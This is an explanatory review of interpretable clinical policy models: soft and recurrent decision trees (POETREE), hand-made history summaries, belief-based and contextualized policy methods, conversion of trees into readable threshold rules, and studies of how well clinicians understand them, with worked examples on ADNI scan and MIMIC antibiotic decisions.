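In their experiments, Pace and colleagues started each tree with two levels of gates and allowed at most five. They started with two because smaller trees could end up with rules that were too simple. They judged each split by the AUROC on a random 10% of the training data. Pruning branches with an average path probability below 5% reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

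The new leaves in step 2 start as copies of the old one so that the tree keeps what it has learned, but they need some random noise to make them differ. The first gate in the worked example could learn because the loss differed between its two sides. If both new leaves are identical, the loss is the same on both sides and the gradient for the new gate is zero. Temel (2026) proved in *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* that if the gate also starts at 0.5, both leaves receive the same updates and stay identical, so the split never has any effect.

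Temel measured the effect of leaving out the noise by adding whole levels to trees that started with two leaves. On 13 datasets with two classes, leaving it out did not reduce accuracy on average, because two leaves were usually enough. On seven datasets with more classes, it lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. The amount of noise hardly mattered. This problem could also affect a yes-or-no scan decision, because a recurrent tree also stores history summaries in its leaves and so may need more than two.

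On ADNI, the grown trees performed better than trees of any fixed depth and had about 40% fewer parameters than a fixed tree of the same depth. They also trained faster than fixed trees with four or five levels. Temel found a similar reduction on eight datasets with four to eleven classes. Trees grown one leaf at a time used 23% of the splits of a complete six-level tree and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy.

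The average tree depth on ADNI was 3.3, and it fell to 2.4 when Pace and colleagues halved the data. They see this as a safeguard against overfitting. But more records of the same clinicians' decisions can produce a deeper tree, so a short tree is weak evidence that clinicians follow a simple rule.

*POETREE* also grows its tree greedily. It tests one split at a time, which does not guarantee the best overall shape, a criticism that *Growing Deep Forests Efficiently with Soft Routing and Learned Connectivity* (2020) makes of soft trees in general. The final round of training can correct the weights of earlier gates, but it cannot add a split that the validation test rejected. The ADNI validation set has only about 150 patients, so a small rise in AUROC on that test may be due to chance.

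### Starting from a published guideline

Training can start from an existing guideline instead of random weights, because a gate can express a guideline's test directly. For example, if an input is 1 when the dementia rating is severe and 0 otherwise, a gate with a weight of 4 and a bias of −2 sends 88% of the probability to the right-hand branch for a severe rating and 12% for any other. Gradient descent can then adjust the weights to fit the records.

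Pace and colleagues did this with the tree that they and a physician had condensed from the published Alzheimer's flowchart, after adding a little noise to its parameters. Training took an average of 141 seconds instead of 205.

The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all cut-offs, rose from 0.82 to 0.84. Precision is the share of predicted scans that doctors ordered, and recall is the share of ordered scans that the model predicted. The gain is small, with a standard error of 0.01 on each figure, and the AUROC stayed at 0.62. A tree with no history reached 0.72 on the precision-recall measure despite an AUROC close to chance, because scans are common in ADNI.

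The time saved by starting from a guideline hardly matters when training takes a few minutes. Starting there may be more useful for keeping the tree in a form that clinicians recognise, especially where records are scarce. But it also makes the trained tree weaker evidence of whether clinicians followed the guideline, because any resemblance may come partly from the starting point.

### Failed runs and unfamiliar patients

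Pace and colleagues call the training "temperamental". From some random starting points, the tree did not improve at all. They restarted a run if the loss had not fallen by more than 5% after five passes through the data, and averaged their results over five runs with different starting points and data splits. Restarting removes failed runs, but does not ensure that the successful ones produce trees with the same tests. A hospital that retrains its tree on new records could get a different rule even if its clinicians have not changed how they work.

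The other weakness comes from behaviour cloning itself. The tree learns from patients whom clinicians treated, but its own decisions can lead to situations that those clinicians rarely allowed. If a cloned antibiotic policy departed from usual practice at 5% of time steps, and the departures were independent, about 26% of patients would experience at least one departure over six time steps. In reality, one error makes another more likely. A patient who has gone without a needed antibiotic for several time steps looks unlike most patients in the records, so the policy has little basis for its next decision. This may have contributed to the failures of the cloned insulin policies in Frost and colleagues' simulated trial, although the binned data had already distorted what those policies learned.

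A soft tree does not indicate when a patient is unlike those in its training data. Suppose the tree in the worked example is applied to a patient whose temperature is 3 standard deviations above average and whose white cell count is 2 below. Pace and colleagues note that fever and an abnormally high or low white cell count are both recognised signs of infection. Yet the most likely path, right and then left, ends at a leaf that gives only a 50% probability of antibiotics, compared with 90% for the first patient. The path probability is 0.78, much higher than the first patient's 0.48, because it measures how clearly a patient falls on one side of each gate. It can be high even if the training data contain no similar patients.

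Robotics and game researchers can reduce this drift with DAgger (dataset aggregation). *SPOT* (2025), a paper on decision-tree policies, explains that the program follows its current policy, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct actions, and the program trains again on the larger dataset. In intensive care, this would mean letting an unfinished policy treat patients. Clinicians could label simulated cases instead, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulator is.

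Drift is a smaller problem when clinicians keep making the decisions. If the tree only describes or suggests an action, each new observation reflects the care the clinician chose, so the tree's errors do not build up in the same way. Patients from another hospital, or with a disease that is rare in the records, can still differ from most patients in the training data at the first time step.

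## Carrying a patient's history from one time step to the next

The *recurrent decision tree* in *POETREE* (Pace et al.) can distinguish between two patients with the same results today because its gates also use a summary of each patient's history.

### Three outputs from each leaf

Each leaf of a recurrent tree stores three things:

- the action probabilities
- a *history vector*, a short row of numbers between −1 and 1 that becomes an input at the next time step
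- a forecast of the patient's next measurements

The gates and leaves stay the same at every time step, and only the inputs change. In this invented tree for the scan decision, the history vector has a single number, h. The first gate sends anyone with a severe dementia rating to a "no scan" leaf. For everyone else, the second gate computes

2v + 3h − 1

where v is 1 if the last scan showed below-average hippocampal volume and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, each gate sends the whole patient one way.

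| Leaf | Action | h for the next visit | Forecast for the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe rating | No scan | −0.9 | Severe rating |
| Sum above 0 | Scan | 0.5 | Questionable rating, below-average volume |
| Sum of 0 or less | No scan | −0.3 | Normal rating |

The next table follows one patient through the tree over three visits, with h starting at 0.

| Visit | Rating | Last scan | h from before | Sum at second gate | Action | h passed on |
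|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questionable | Below average | 0 | 1.0 | Scan | 0.5 |
| 2 | Questionable | Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | Scan | 0.5 |
| 3 | Severe | Average | 0.5 | Not reached | No scan | −0.9 |

A new patient with the same rating and scan result as this patient had at the second visit would have a sum of −1 and get no scan. For a given patient at a given visit, 3h is a constant, so the history shifts the threshold at the gate.

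Medical records don't contain correct values for the history vector h, so training has to find them indirectly. If the tree predicts the wrong action at the second visit, gradient descent can adjust the h stored in the leaf the patient reached at the first visit. Because these adjustments aim only to improve later predictions, the resulting values may not mean anything to a doctor.

The forecast has its own part of the loss:

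δ₁‖z − z̃‖² + δ₂ D(π(z), π(z̃))

Here z is the next set of measurements and z̃ is the forecast. The first term penalises the distance between them. The second term uses D, which measures how much the tree's action probabilities differ between the real measurements and the forecast. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ set the weight of each term. On ADNI, a tree trained only on actions matched 78% of decisions, but its forecasts had a relative error of 60%. Adding the first term reduced the error to 7% but lowered accuracy to 75%. With both terms, the error was 16% and accuracy was 77%. The differences in accuracy are about the size of the standard errors.

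A leaf's forecast is closer to the usual course of the patients who reach that leaf than to the expected effect of a treatment, which Pace and colleagues say it captures. Because of confounding, the difference between the forecasts of an "antibiotics" leaf and a "no antibiotics" leaf does not measure the drug's effect.

### What history adds on the scan task

Pace and colleagues compared four tree models that handled history differently on the ADNI scan task. The first was a tree with no history. In the second, a neural network summarised the history and gave the summary to a tree. The third used one tree to summarise the history and another to choose the action. The fourth was the recurrent tree. Clinicians scored each model out of ten for how well they could understand it.

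| Source of history | Parameters | Area under precision-recall curve | Clinician rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 0.72 | 9.3 |
| Neural network feeding a tree | 253 | 0.83 | 5.0 |
| One tree feeding another | 167 | 0.80 | 6.3 |
| One recurrent tree | 122 | 0.82 | 8.3 |

History clearly helps, but its source matters much less, since the three areas under the curve range only from 0.80 to 0.83 and have standard errors of up to 0.02. The ratings differ more, but only five clinicians gave them.

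The history in this task is also very short, so a more powerful memory can add little. Pace and colleagues tried seven formulas for the history vector. A version with fixed numbers in each leaf matched 76% of decisions with 130 parameters, and a version with a small recurrent neural network in each leaf matched the same percentage with 847.

Their simulated doctor, who treats anyone with a positive test in the last three time steps, was harder to copy. Fixed vectors are enough for this rule in principle. The tree needs one leaf for a positive test now, one for a positive test one step ago, one for two steps ago and one for everybody else. Each vector only has to record which leaf the patient was in at the previous step. Such a solution was hard to find by training, so the team used a formula in which the new vector also depends on the old one.

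### Eight numbers without a meaning

The recurrent tree's weak point is its history vector, which on ADNI consists of eight numbers with no clinical meaning. A reader can see that a threshold has changed since the last visit but not why. The surveyed clinicians liked the idea of one visit's leaf leading to the next visit's tree, but Pace and colleagues list the unreadable vector among the method's limitations.

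Reducing a patient's history to a single number lowered accuracy by less than 5%. A single number is easier to plot over time, but a loss close to 5% could cancel the entire gain from including history, since a soft tree without history matched 75% of decisions and the full recurrent tree matched 78%.

When each leaf has a fixed vector, the history can be made readable in a simpler way. The most likely leaf supplies the vector, so the only possible vectors are the starting one and one for each leaf. The eight numbers in effect label the leaf where the last visit ended. A tree with three levels of gates has at most eight leaves, so a hospital could print nine small trees, one for the first visit and one to follow each leaf. A reader could then trace a patient through every visit and ignore the vector. This stops working if the new vector also depends on the old one, because the number of possible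 histories then grows with each visit.

### Summaries written by hand

A researcher can also decide in advance what to keep from the past, such as the number of earlier scans or the highest disease activity so far. An ordinary tree can test these values like any other measurement.

Matsson and colleagues (2024) compared representations of patient history using two main operations. *Truncation* keeps only the last few time steps, and *aggregation* combines the values from all time steps into a total, maximum or mean. In their example, a patient with rheumatoid arthritis has disease activity scores of 4.7, 10.5, 7.2, 8.4 and 9.1. Truncation to three visits leaves 7.2, 8.4 and 9.1, which omits the early flare of 10.5. Taking the maximum keeps that score but not when it occurred.

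The four datasets covered 1,605 people in ADNI, 4,391 people with arthritis in a US registry, 20,932 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 7,977 with chronic lung disease. The median record had 3 time steps in ADNI, 5 in the arthritis registry, 13 in the sepsis dataset and 18 in the lung disease dataset. The table shows the AUROC of an ordinary tree as it receives more of the history, with a recurrent neural network for comparison.

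| Information given to the model | MRI scan | Arthritis | Sepsis | Lung disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current measurements | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Previous action | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Current measurements and previous action | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| The same, plus totals from the whole history | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| The same, plus details of the two earlier time steps | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
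| Full history (neural network) | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Given a few totals from the patient's history, a tree comes close to the neural network on every task, and keeping the details of earlier time steps adds almost nothing. Matsson (2025) draws the same conclusion in his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, and adds that a readable model helps people judge whether the data leave out a confounder.

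Totals make a large difference only in the scan task, where they worked much better than maximums or means. A likely reason is that a running total also reflects how many visits the patient has had, which is a good clue to whether a scan was due under ADNI's fixed timetable.

The high scores for the previous action are partly misleading, because it predicts worst when the patient's condition is changing and the doctor has a real choice to make. Matsson and colleagues split the sepsis patients by how fast their early-warning score was changing. They compared a simple model that used only the previous treatment with a neural network that compares patients with typical past cases. The simple model's AUROC was about 7% lower than the network's in two groups with fairly steady scores, and 9% to 11% lower in the groups whose scores were falling or rising fastest. The previous treatment also predicted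 poorly early in the stay and well later.

Hand-made summaries also need a rule for the first time step, when there is no previous action. Matsson and colleagues recorded the missing action as "no scan" in ADNI and as a dose of zero in intensive care. A clinician reading the tree would need to know this, since "no scan last time" could also mean that the patient is new.

### One tree for switching, another for the new treatment

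When the previous treatment strongly predicts the next one, a single tree tends to split on it near the top and then repeat the same clinical tests under each branch. Matsson and colleagues found this in their 2025 work on arthritis, so they used a separate tree to decide whether to switch treatments.

The switch tree gives the probability s that the patient changes treatment. The treatment tree, trained only on visits where a change took place, gives a probability rₖ for each treatment k. If c is the current treatment, the combined probabilities are

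P(c) = 1 − s

P(k) = s · rₖ / (1 − r_c) for every other treatment k

Dividing by 1 − r_c rescales the probabilities of the other treatments to sum to 1 after the current treatment is excluded. Suppose the switch tree gives a 20% chance of a change, and the treatment tree gives 50% to the current drug, 30% to a second and 20% to a third. If the treatment changes, the second drug has a 60% chance of being chosen and the third has a 40% chance. The overall probabilities are therefore 80% for staying on the current drug, 12% for switching to the second and 8% for switching to the third.

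The full model has another tree for the first prescription. The table shows averages over 50 random splits of the data. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of each treatment and how often clinicians chose it.

| Model | Arthritis AUROC | Arthritis calibration error | Sepsis AUROC | Sepsis calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0.920 | 2.7% | 0.869 | 0.4% |
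| Switch and treatment trees | 0.928 | 2.6% | 0.860 | 0.5% |
| Switch, treatment and first-prescription trees | 0.949 | 1.3% | 0.868 | 0.5% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.918 | 2.4% | 0.881 | 0.5% |

Most of the gain in arthritis came from the first-prescription tree. Separating the decision to switch from the choice of new treatment added less than one percentage point of AUROC. In sepsis, where "switch" has no clear meaning, this separation lowered AUROC slightly.

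The better reason to separate the trees is that doctors can use each to answer a question they ask. In the arthritis data, the switch tree shows that patients often change treatment after a period on conventional antirheumatic drugs or on none, especially if their disease is active. For one large group, the chance of a switch is below 7%. The treatment tree shows that patients who leave a conventional drug usually move to a combination that includes a TNF inhibitor, a drug that blocks an inflammatory protein. Matsson and colleagues also used these trees to build treatment recommendations.

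### Beliefs about the disease

A different approach is to summarise the past as a belief about the patient's disease state. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called INTERPOLE. For the ADNI scan decision, the states are normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia.

After each visit, the model updates the belief b with

b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ b(s) · T(s′ | s, a) · O(z | a, s′)

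T is the probability that the patient moves from state s to state s′ after action a, and O is the probability of observing z in the new state. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 50% chance of being normal, 40% of having mild impairment and 10% of having dementia. A scan then shows below-average volume, which the doctor expects in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients in those states. If the disease has not changed since the last visit, multiplying each state's chance by how often that state produces such a scan gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.08. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives updated chances of 26%, 53% and 21%.

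A reader sees the belief as a point in a triangle whose corners are the three states. Each action also has a point, μₐ, and the nearer the belief is to that point, the more likely the action:

π(a | b) ∝ exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²)

The choice becomes less random as η increases and is nearly certain when η is large. With two actions, the boundary between "scan" and "no scan" is a straight line across the triangle, and a patient's visits form a path that may cross it. One ADNI patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the learned policy strongly favoured one. A scan at the third visit then moved the belief to near-certain impairment.

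INTERPOLE estimates the beliefs that best explain a doctor's actions, even if the doctor's beliefs are wrong. Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor who underestimated how often a test misses the disease. INTERPOLE correctly found that this doctor declared patients healthy at about 90% confidence. A method that first estimated how the disease and test really behave gave a figure of about 70%, because it assumed that the doctor's beliefs were accurate.

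All nine clinicians whom Hüyük and colleagues consulted preferred the path of beliefs to a plain list of tests and actions. The five clinicians in the *POETREE* survey found it unclear how test results place a patient at a particular point in the triangle, and said that the layout hides the usual progression from normal to impaired to demented. Many patients also fall between the named states.

A single line can separate the impairment corner from the normal and dementia corners, leaving both in one connected "no scan" region. The geometry therefore does not support Pace and colleagues' argument that INTERPOLE cannot show fewer scans after a dementia diagnosis because this region would need to be in two pieces.

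A more serious limit of INTERPOLE is that a probability of being ill does not reliably record the time since the last positive test. The simulated doctor's rule depends on that time, and INTERPOLE copied the doctor with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the recurrent tree. Someone must also name the disease states in advance, which is reasonable for dementia but harder for an intensive-care patient with several failing organs. A belief over more than a few states is also hard to draw.

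### A new model for each context

The last approach uses a neural network to write a simple model for each patient at each time step. In Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, the simple model is a logistic regression:

P(action) = σ(θₜ · xₜ), where θₜ = g(earlier measurements and actions)

The neural network g turns the history into a list of weights θₜ, which turn today's measurements xₜ into a probability. A reader sees one weight for each measurement, plus an intercept that gives the baseline tendency to act.

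For antibiotics in MIMIC-III, all patients have the same weights at the first time step. The weights then split into two groups, which correspond almost perfectly to whether the patient had antibiotics the day before. The intercept is positive for patients who did, so the default is to continue treatment. For these patients, a high level of creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, lowers the chance of another day's treatment. Deuschel and colleagues interpret this as doctors weighing side effects. Another possible explanation is that doctors space out doses of some antibiotics when the kidneys clear them slowly, which could leave a day without a dose even though treatment continues. The two explanations cannot be told apart from the weights. One of the team's examples of the creatinine effect is based on only seven observations in the training data.

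The recurrent tree uses a patient's history only to add a constant at each gate, whereas Deuschel and colleagues' method can change the weight of every measurement. They criticise the tree for this, but it is more flexible than they imply. Although history can't change the weights within a single gate, a different constant can send the patient down another branch, where the gates give the measurements different weights.

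On antibiotics, they report an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for *POETREE*, the previous best readable method. On MRI scans, they report 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the previous best, a single logistic regression fitted to all patients. They give the relative gains as 22% and 7.7%.

Much of the antibiotics gain may come from differences in experimental set-up. Deuschel and colleagues copied the *POETREE* score from the original paper instead of running the method on their own version of the data. Both teams also tested an ordinary recurrent neural network, which should score about the same in both sets of experiments if the conditions match. It scored 0.67 in the *POETREE* experiments and 0.83 to 0.84 in the later ones.

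The evidence on scans is better, because Matsson and colleagues ran the methods on the same ADNI data. Contextualized Policy Recovery scored 0.69, about the same as the recurrent neural network and higher than the ordinary tree with totals or the recurrent tree. But a patient's history may add little beyond the visit number in these data. Deuschel and colleagues found that a separate logistic regression for each visit and combination of features reached 0.71, almost as good as their own method.

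They also built a "global" version, in which every past measurement and action adds its own term to the prediction. At each time step, the model updates a running total μ:

μₜ = α(βₜ₋₁ · [xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁]) + (1 − α)μₜ₋₁

It then adds μₜ to θₜ · xₜ before applying σ. The constant α controls how quickly the influence of old visits fades. A reader can see, for example, how much last Tuesday's temperature contributed to today's prediction. This method did not reduce performance on scans, but it lowered AUROC on antibiotics by two to three percentage points. A neural network still sets the weights θ and β, so the reader can see the size of each contribution but not why it has that size.

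### Tracing a decision back to the first visit

A practical test of these methods is whether someone with the patient's full chart could work out the decision by hand.

| Method | What carries the history | What a reader can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree with hand-made summaries | Named values, such as the number of past scans | The whole decision |
| Switch and treatment trees | Named values and the current treatment | The whole decision, after combining the trees |
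| INTERPOLE | Probabilities of named disease states | The whole decision, with a calculation at each visit |
| Recurrent tree with fixed vectors | The last leaf reached | The last step, or the whole decision if all the trees are printed |
| Recurrent tree with more complex vectors | Unnamed numbers | The last step |
| Neural network feeding a tree | Unnamed numbers | The last step |
| Contextualized Policy Recovery | A neural network | The last step |
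| Contextualized Policy Recovery, global version | A neural network and a running total | The size of every contribution |

INTERPOLE passes only with some effort. For the scan task, the reader would need 18 probabilities of moving between disease states and 72 observation probabilities. Most clinicians would have to trust the computer's arithmetic, but could still check whether the resulting belief was sensible.

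The rule for the current visit can be easy to read and still hide a mistake from an earlier visit. Suppose that, at the first visit in the invented example, someone records the dementia rating as severe when it is only questionable. The tree passes on h = −0.9. The doctor orders a scan anyway, and it shows below-average volume. At the second visit, the sum is 2 − 2.7 − 1 = −1.7, so the tree recommends no scan. With the correct rating, the sum would have been 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, and the tree would have recommended one. The rule displayed at the second visit would be "no scan" for any hippocampal volume, with nothing to indicate the mistyped rating. A tree that tested "severe rating at an earlier visit" would make the error visible.

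Following one decision is also easier than understanding a whole policy. For arthritis patients who changed treatment, Matsson and colleagues needed a tree with about 30 leaves to get close to the best accuracy. Any single path through it is short enough to check, but few people could keep the entire tree in mind. They suggest that such a tree may be acceptable for supporting individual decisions, but that a description of how clinicians practise should be readable as a whole.

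For most clinical tasks, it is therefore sensible to start with an ordinary tree that uses the current measurements, the last action and a few totals. A learned history hides part of the decision, so it is justified only if it predicts clearly better. In these comparisons, the largest advantage of any learned history over such a tree was about four percentage points of AUROC, on the scan task, and the recurrent tree had no advantage.

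## Turning the trained tree into a rule clinicians can read

At each gate of a trained *POETREE* tree in the antibiotic task, a reader would have to multiply eight measurements and the history vector by their weights and add up the results. Pace and colleagues therefore convert the trained tree into a per-timestep rule that compares one measurement with one threshold at each gate. The conversion makes the tree readable but also changes some of its decisions.

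### From a weighted sum to a threshold

A patient is more likely to go right than left at a gate when the weighted sum is above zero:

b + Σ uⱼhⱼ + Σ wᵢzᵢ > 0

Here b is the gate's constant, h is the history vector with weights u, and z is the current observation with weights w. Four steps turn this into a readable test:

1. Fold the history into the constant. For one patient at one time step, the history vector is already fixed, so its share of the sum is a single number. Adding it to b gives a new constant, b′ = b + Σ uⱼhⱼ.
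2. Keep only the measurement with the largest weight, ignoring the sign. The test becomes b′ + wz > 0, where w and z now stand for that weight and that measurement.
3. Solve for the threshold. If w is positive, the patient goes right when z is above −b′/w. If w is negative, the patient goes right when z is below it.
4. Prune the branches that few patients reach.

The second step comes from Silva and colleagues' *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

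Suppose temperature has the largest weight at a gate, 1.2, and the gate's constant is −0.6. The history is a single number, h, with a weight of 1. It starts at 0 and rises to 0.5 after a worrying time step. The model uses temperature in standard deviations from the average, so the last step before display is to convert the threshold to degrees, here assuming an average of 37.0 °C and a standard deviation of 0.8 °C.

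| | h | Constant b′ | Threshold | Displayed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First time step | 0 | −0.6 | 0.50 | Above 37.4 °C? |
| After a worrying time step | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.08 | Above 37.1 °C? |

A clinician sees the threshold fall and can take it as extra caution about a patient who has already caused concern.

History works differently when a measurement has only two values, so in a scan tree it mostly switches tests on and off. For example, an input might be 1 if the dementia rating is severe and 0 if it is not. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.08 then divide patients in the same way. The displayed rule changes only when the threshold moves below 0 or above 1, because the gate then sends every patient to the same side.

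Pruning removes the branches that such thresholds leave empty, along with branches that contradict an earlier split. In one ADNI tree, patients reached a gate only if their hippocampal volume was below average, yet one of that gate's branches was for patients whose volume was not below average. Soft training allows such contradictions because every patient reaches every node with some probability.

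The pruning rule is crude because it removes any branch with an average path probability below 5%, whether the combination of values it describes is impossible or just rare. If 4% of patients have a low temperature and a very high white cell count, their branch is removed and they get the recommendation meant for patients on a neighbouring branch. In intensive care, these may be the patients in most danger. It would be safer to prune impossible branches automatically and ask a clinician about the rare ones.

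### What the displayed rule leaves out

Suppose the gate in the example also gives blood pressure a weight of −0.8, because low blood pressure can be a sign of severe infection. At the first time step, a patient's temperature is 0.6 standard deviations above average, or about 37.5 °C, and blood pressure is 0.5 above average. The full gate computes

1.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.28

and the patient goes left. The displayed rule ignores blood pressure and computes 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.12, so the patient goes right. A clinician would see a temperature of 37.5 °C, a threshold of 37.4 °C and possibly a recommendation that belongs to the other branch.

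Pace and colleagues measured how much the conversion reduced accuracy. The table shows the share of clinicians' decisions that each version matched, with standard errors of at most one percentage point.

| Version of the tree | ADNI scans | MIMIC antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Full weighted sums | 77.6% | 79.9% |
| Single thresholds | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| Single thresholds, adjusted with predicted measurements | 75.4% | 76.0% |
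| Single thresholds, adjusted with true measurements | 76.9% | 77.8% |

The simple conversion loses 2.9 percentage points on ADNI and 4.0 on MIMIC. The loss on ADNI is about as large as the full tree's gain from using history.

The third row uses each leaf's forecast of the patient's next measurements. Instead of dropping blood pressure, the program uses its predicted value to adjust the temperature threshold. If the forecast is 0.3 above average, the threshold becomes (0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3)/1.2 = 0.7, and the patient correctly goes left. If it is only 0.1 above average, the threshold is 0.57 and the patient still goes right. The adjustment recovered 0.7 points on ADNI and only 0.1 on MIMIC, both within the margin of error. The forecasts were also worse on MIMIC, with an average relative error of 26%, compared with 13% on ADNI.

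In the last row, the constant includes the true values of the other measurements, so the single-variable test is algebraically the same as the full gate. The MIMIC tree still scored 2.1 points below the original, so about half of the loss probably does not come from dropping measurements. A likely cause is the switch from soft to hard gates. The full tree uses the leaf with the highest path probability, whereas a reader takes the likelier branch at each gate. Suppose a patient has a 55% chance of going right, split equally between two leaves, and a 45% chance of going left, where nearly all of it reaches one leaf. The reader goes right, but the full tree uses the leaf on the left because its probability is nearly 45%, compared with 27.5% for each leaf on the right.

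These figures also do not measure fidelity directly, because they compare each tree with the clinicians rather than with the other tree. The displayed tree can match the clinicians where the full tree does not, so for a yes-or-no decision, a fall from 77.6% to 74.7% could mean that the two trees disagree at anywhere from about 3% to nearly half of visits. Before using such a rule, a hospital would need to know how often the two trees give different answers for the same patient.

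### Training trees that need less simplification

One way to reduce the loss is *L1 regularisation*, which shrinks the small weights during training so that dropping them matters less. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. On simulated patients with 15 measurements, it lowered the full tree's accuracy by 0.7% but raised the displayed tree's by 5%.

When Pace and colleagues increased the penalty gradually during training on ADNI, the gap between the full and displayed trees closed because the full tree got worse. Both trees reached an accuracy of 75%, but their AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, compared with 0.62 for the usual full tree.

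Another way is to train with thresholds from the start. Pace and colleagues tried a gate of the form

g(z) = σ(w₁z₁ + b₁) × σ(w₂z₂ + b₂) × … × σ(w_d z_d + b_d)

Each measurement has its own threshold, −bᵢ/wᵢ, and the gate works like a soft "and", sending a patient right only if they pass every threshold. With eight measurements, the gate can have eight thresholds, which is a lot to read, and a patient who passes each with a probability of 0.9 has only a 43% chance of going right.

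| Recurrent tree on ADNI | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full weighted sums | 78% | 0.62 |
| Converted to thresholds after training | 76% | 0.59 |
| Trained with thresholds | 75% | 0.56 |

Training with thresholds did no better than converting to them afterwards. Pace and colleagues suggest that weighted sums give the tree more flexibility early on, when it has few gates and a single threshold separates patients poorly.

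Ordinary decision trees and Marton and colleagues' hard-split trees avoid the problem because their splits are already single thresholds. This is another reason to try an ordinary tree first.

### Which tree is the policy?

A hospital that installs a converted tree has to decide whether the full tree or the displayed one makes the recommendations. If the full tree makes them, the displayed rule sometimes explains them incorrectly. Using the displayed tree shows the reader the real reason for each recommendation, but the policy copies clinicians less accurately. Either choice is defensible if the hospital tests the version it uses.

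*POETREE* reports an AUROC of 0.62 on ADNI and a clinician rating of 8.3 out of ten in its main results, but the two figures come from different versions of the tree. The AUROC is for the full tree, while the clinicians rated drawings of the simplified one, which had an AUROC of 0.59.

The choice also affects later time steps, because the leaf a patient reaches at one step determines the history used at the next. If the full tree puts the patient in one leaf and a clinician follows the displayed rule to another, the next rule will start from a leaf the clinician never saw. A hospital could run both trees and show a warning when they disagree. For the patient in the example, the screen could also show that blood pressure changed the answer.

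*SPOT* argues for treating the small tree as the policy from the beginning. A small tree that imitates a complicated policy may use its few splits to copy decisions that hardly affect the outcome, and the paper cites work in which optimising the small tree directly gave better results. *SPOT*'s method needs the probability of every change in the patient's state after every action, which hospital records do not provide. But the principle would be easy to apply to *POETREE* by keeping a split during tree growth only if it improved the accuracy of the displayed version.

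### The survey of five clinicians

Pace and colleagues surveyed five clinicians of varying seniority who practised in the UK, and asked them to score their understanding of each model out of ten. Each clinician first saw a short presentation on the aim of the work, the ADNI data and the different ways of representing a policy. The team did not reveal which method was its own.

| Model | Average score | Standard error |
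|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| *POETREE* | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| INTERPOLE (beliefs about the disease) | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All five clinicians ranked the models in the same order, with the tree without history first. They found the flow chart closest to how they work, ruling out diagnoses, treatments or tests one at a time. The neural network was shown as a table of visits with eight unexplained numbers in each row, so its low score is not surprising. The tree without history was the worst of the four models at predicting antibiotic prescriptions, with an AUROC of 0.50.

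The survey relied on clinicians' own reports of their understanding, which can be wrong. It did not test whether they could predict what a model would recommend for a new patient or find a mistake in a rule.

An experiment on insulin advice shows how far the two can differ. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had it and that a computer was advising them whether to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw the rule behind each piece of advice, such as a temperature threshold. Another saw similar past cases, and a third saw no explanation. After 18 practice cases, everyone predicted the advice in 30 new ones.

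People who had seen the rules reported better understanding than those with no explanation and were better at naming the factor that decided the advice, but they were not significantly better at predicting the advice. Across all participants, the correlation between stated understanding and correct predictions was −0.007. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but its results don't support using self-ratings in place of a test.

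*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports an online study of 231 people. Those who saw a policy as a tree predicted its actions better than those who read a description in words, yet participants rated one version of the text as more useful than the tree. People with little computing experience also predicted the actions better from that text than from the tree.

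### How size and layout affect reading

The best evidence on tree size comes from people with a background in computing. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) tested a group of 69 data-mining researchers, other computing specialists and students, 52 of whom completed the whole survey. The trees sorted animals into groups such as birds and mammals, and had 3 to 11 leaves, similar in size to the *POETREE* trees for ADNI.

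| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Follow the tree for one animal | 97.6% |
| Check whether a statement agrees with the tree | 96.0% |
| Find what would have to change for a different answer | 87.7% |
| Find an unusual property of a group | 72.8% |

Following a small tree for one case is easy. Working out what would change the answer is harder, and noticing something unusual is harder still. Experts scored 89% at noticing something unusual, and students scored 64%. When clinicians check a learned rule for odd thresholds, their task is closer to this than to following the tree for one case.

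The time readers needed depended most on how deep in the tree the answer was. For the simplest task, a deeper answer significantly increased the time in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves mattered less for a single case, but it had a correlation of 0.97 with how hard people found the tree as a whole. Piltaver and colleagues therefore recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the top. In an antibiotic tree, the patients who need treatment most urgently should have the shortest path.

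Negative statements made people slower and less accurate, and had a larger effect than adding leaves or depth. Converted scan trees produce negative tests such as "not severe", so replacing them with labels such as "normal or questionable" would probably make the trees easier to read.

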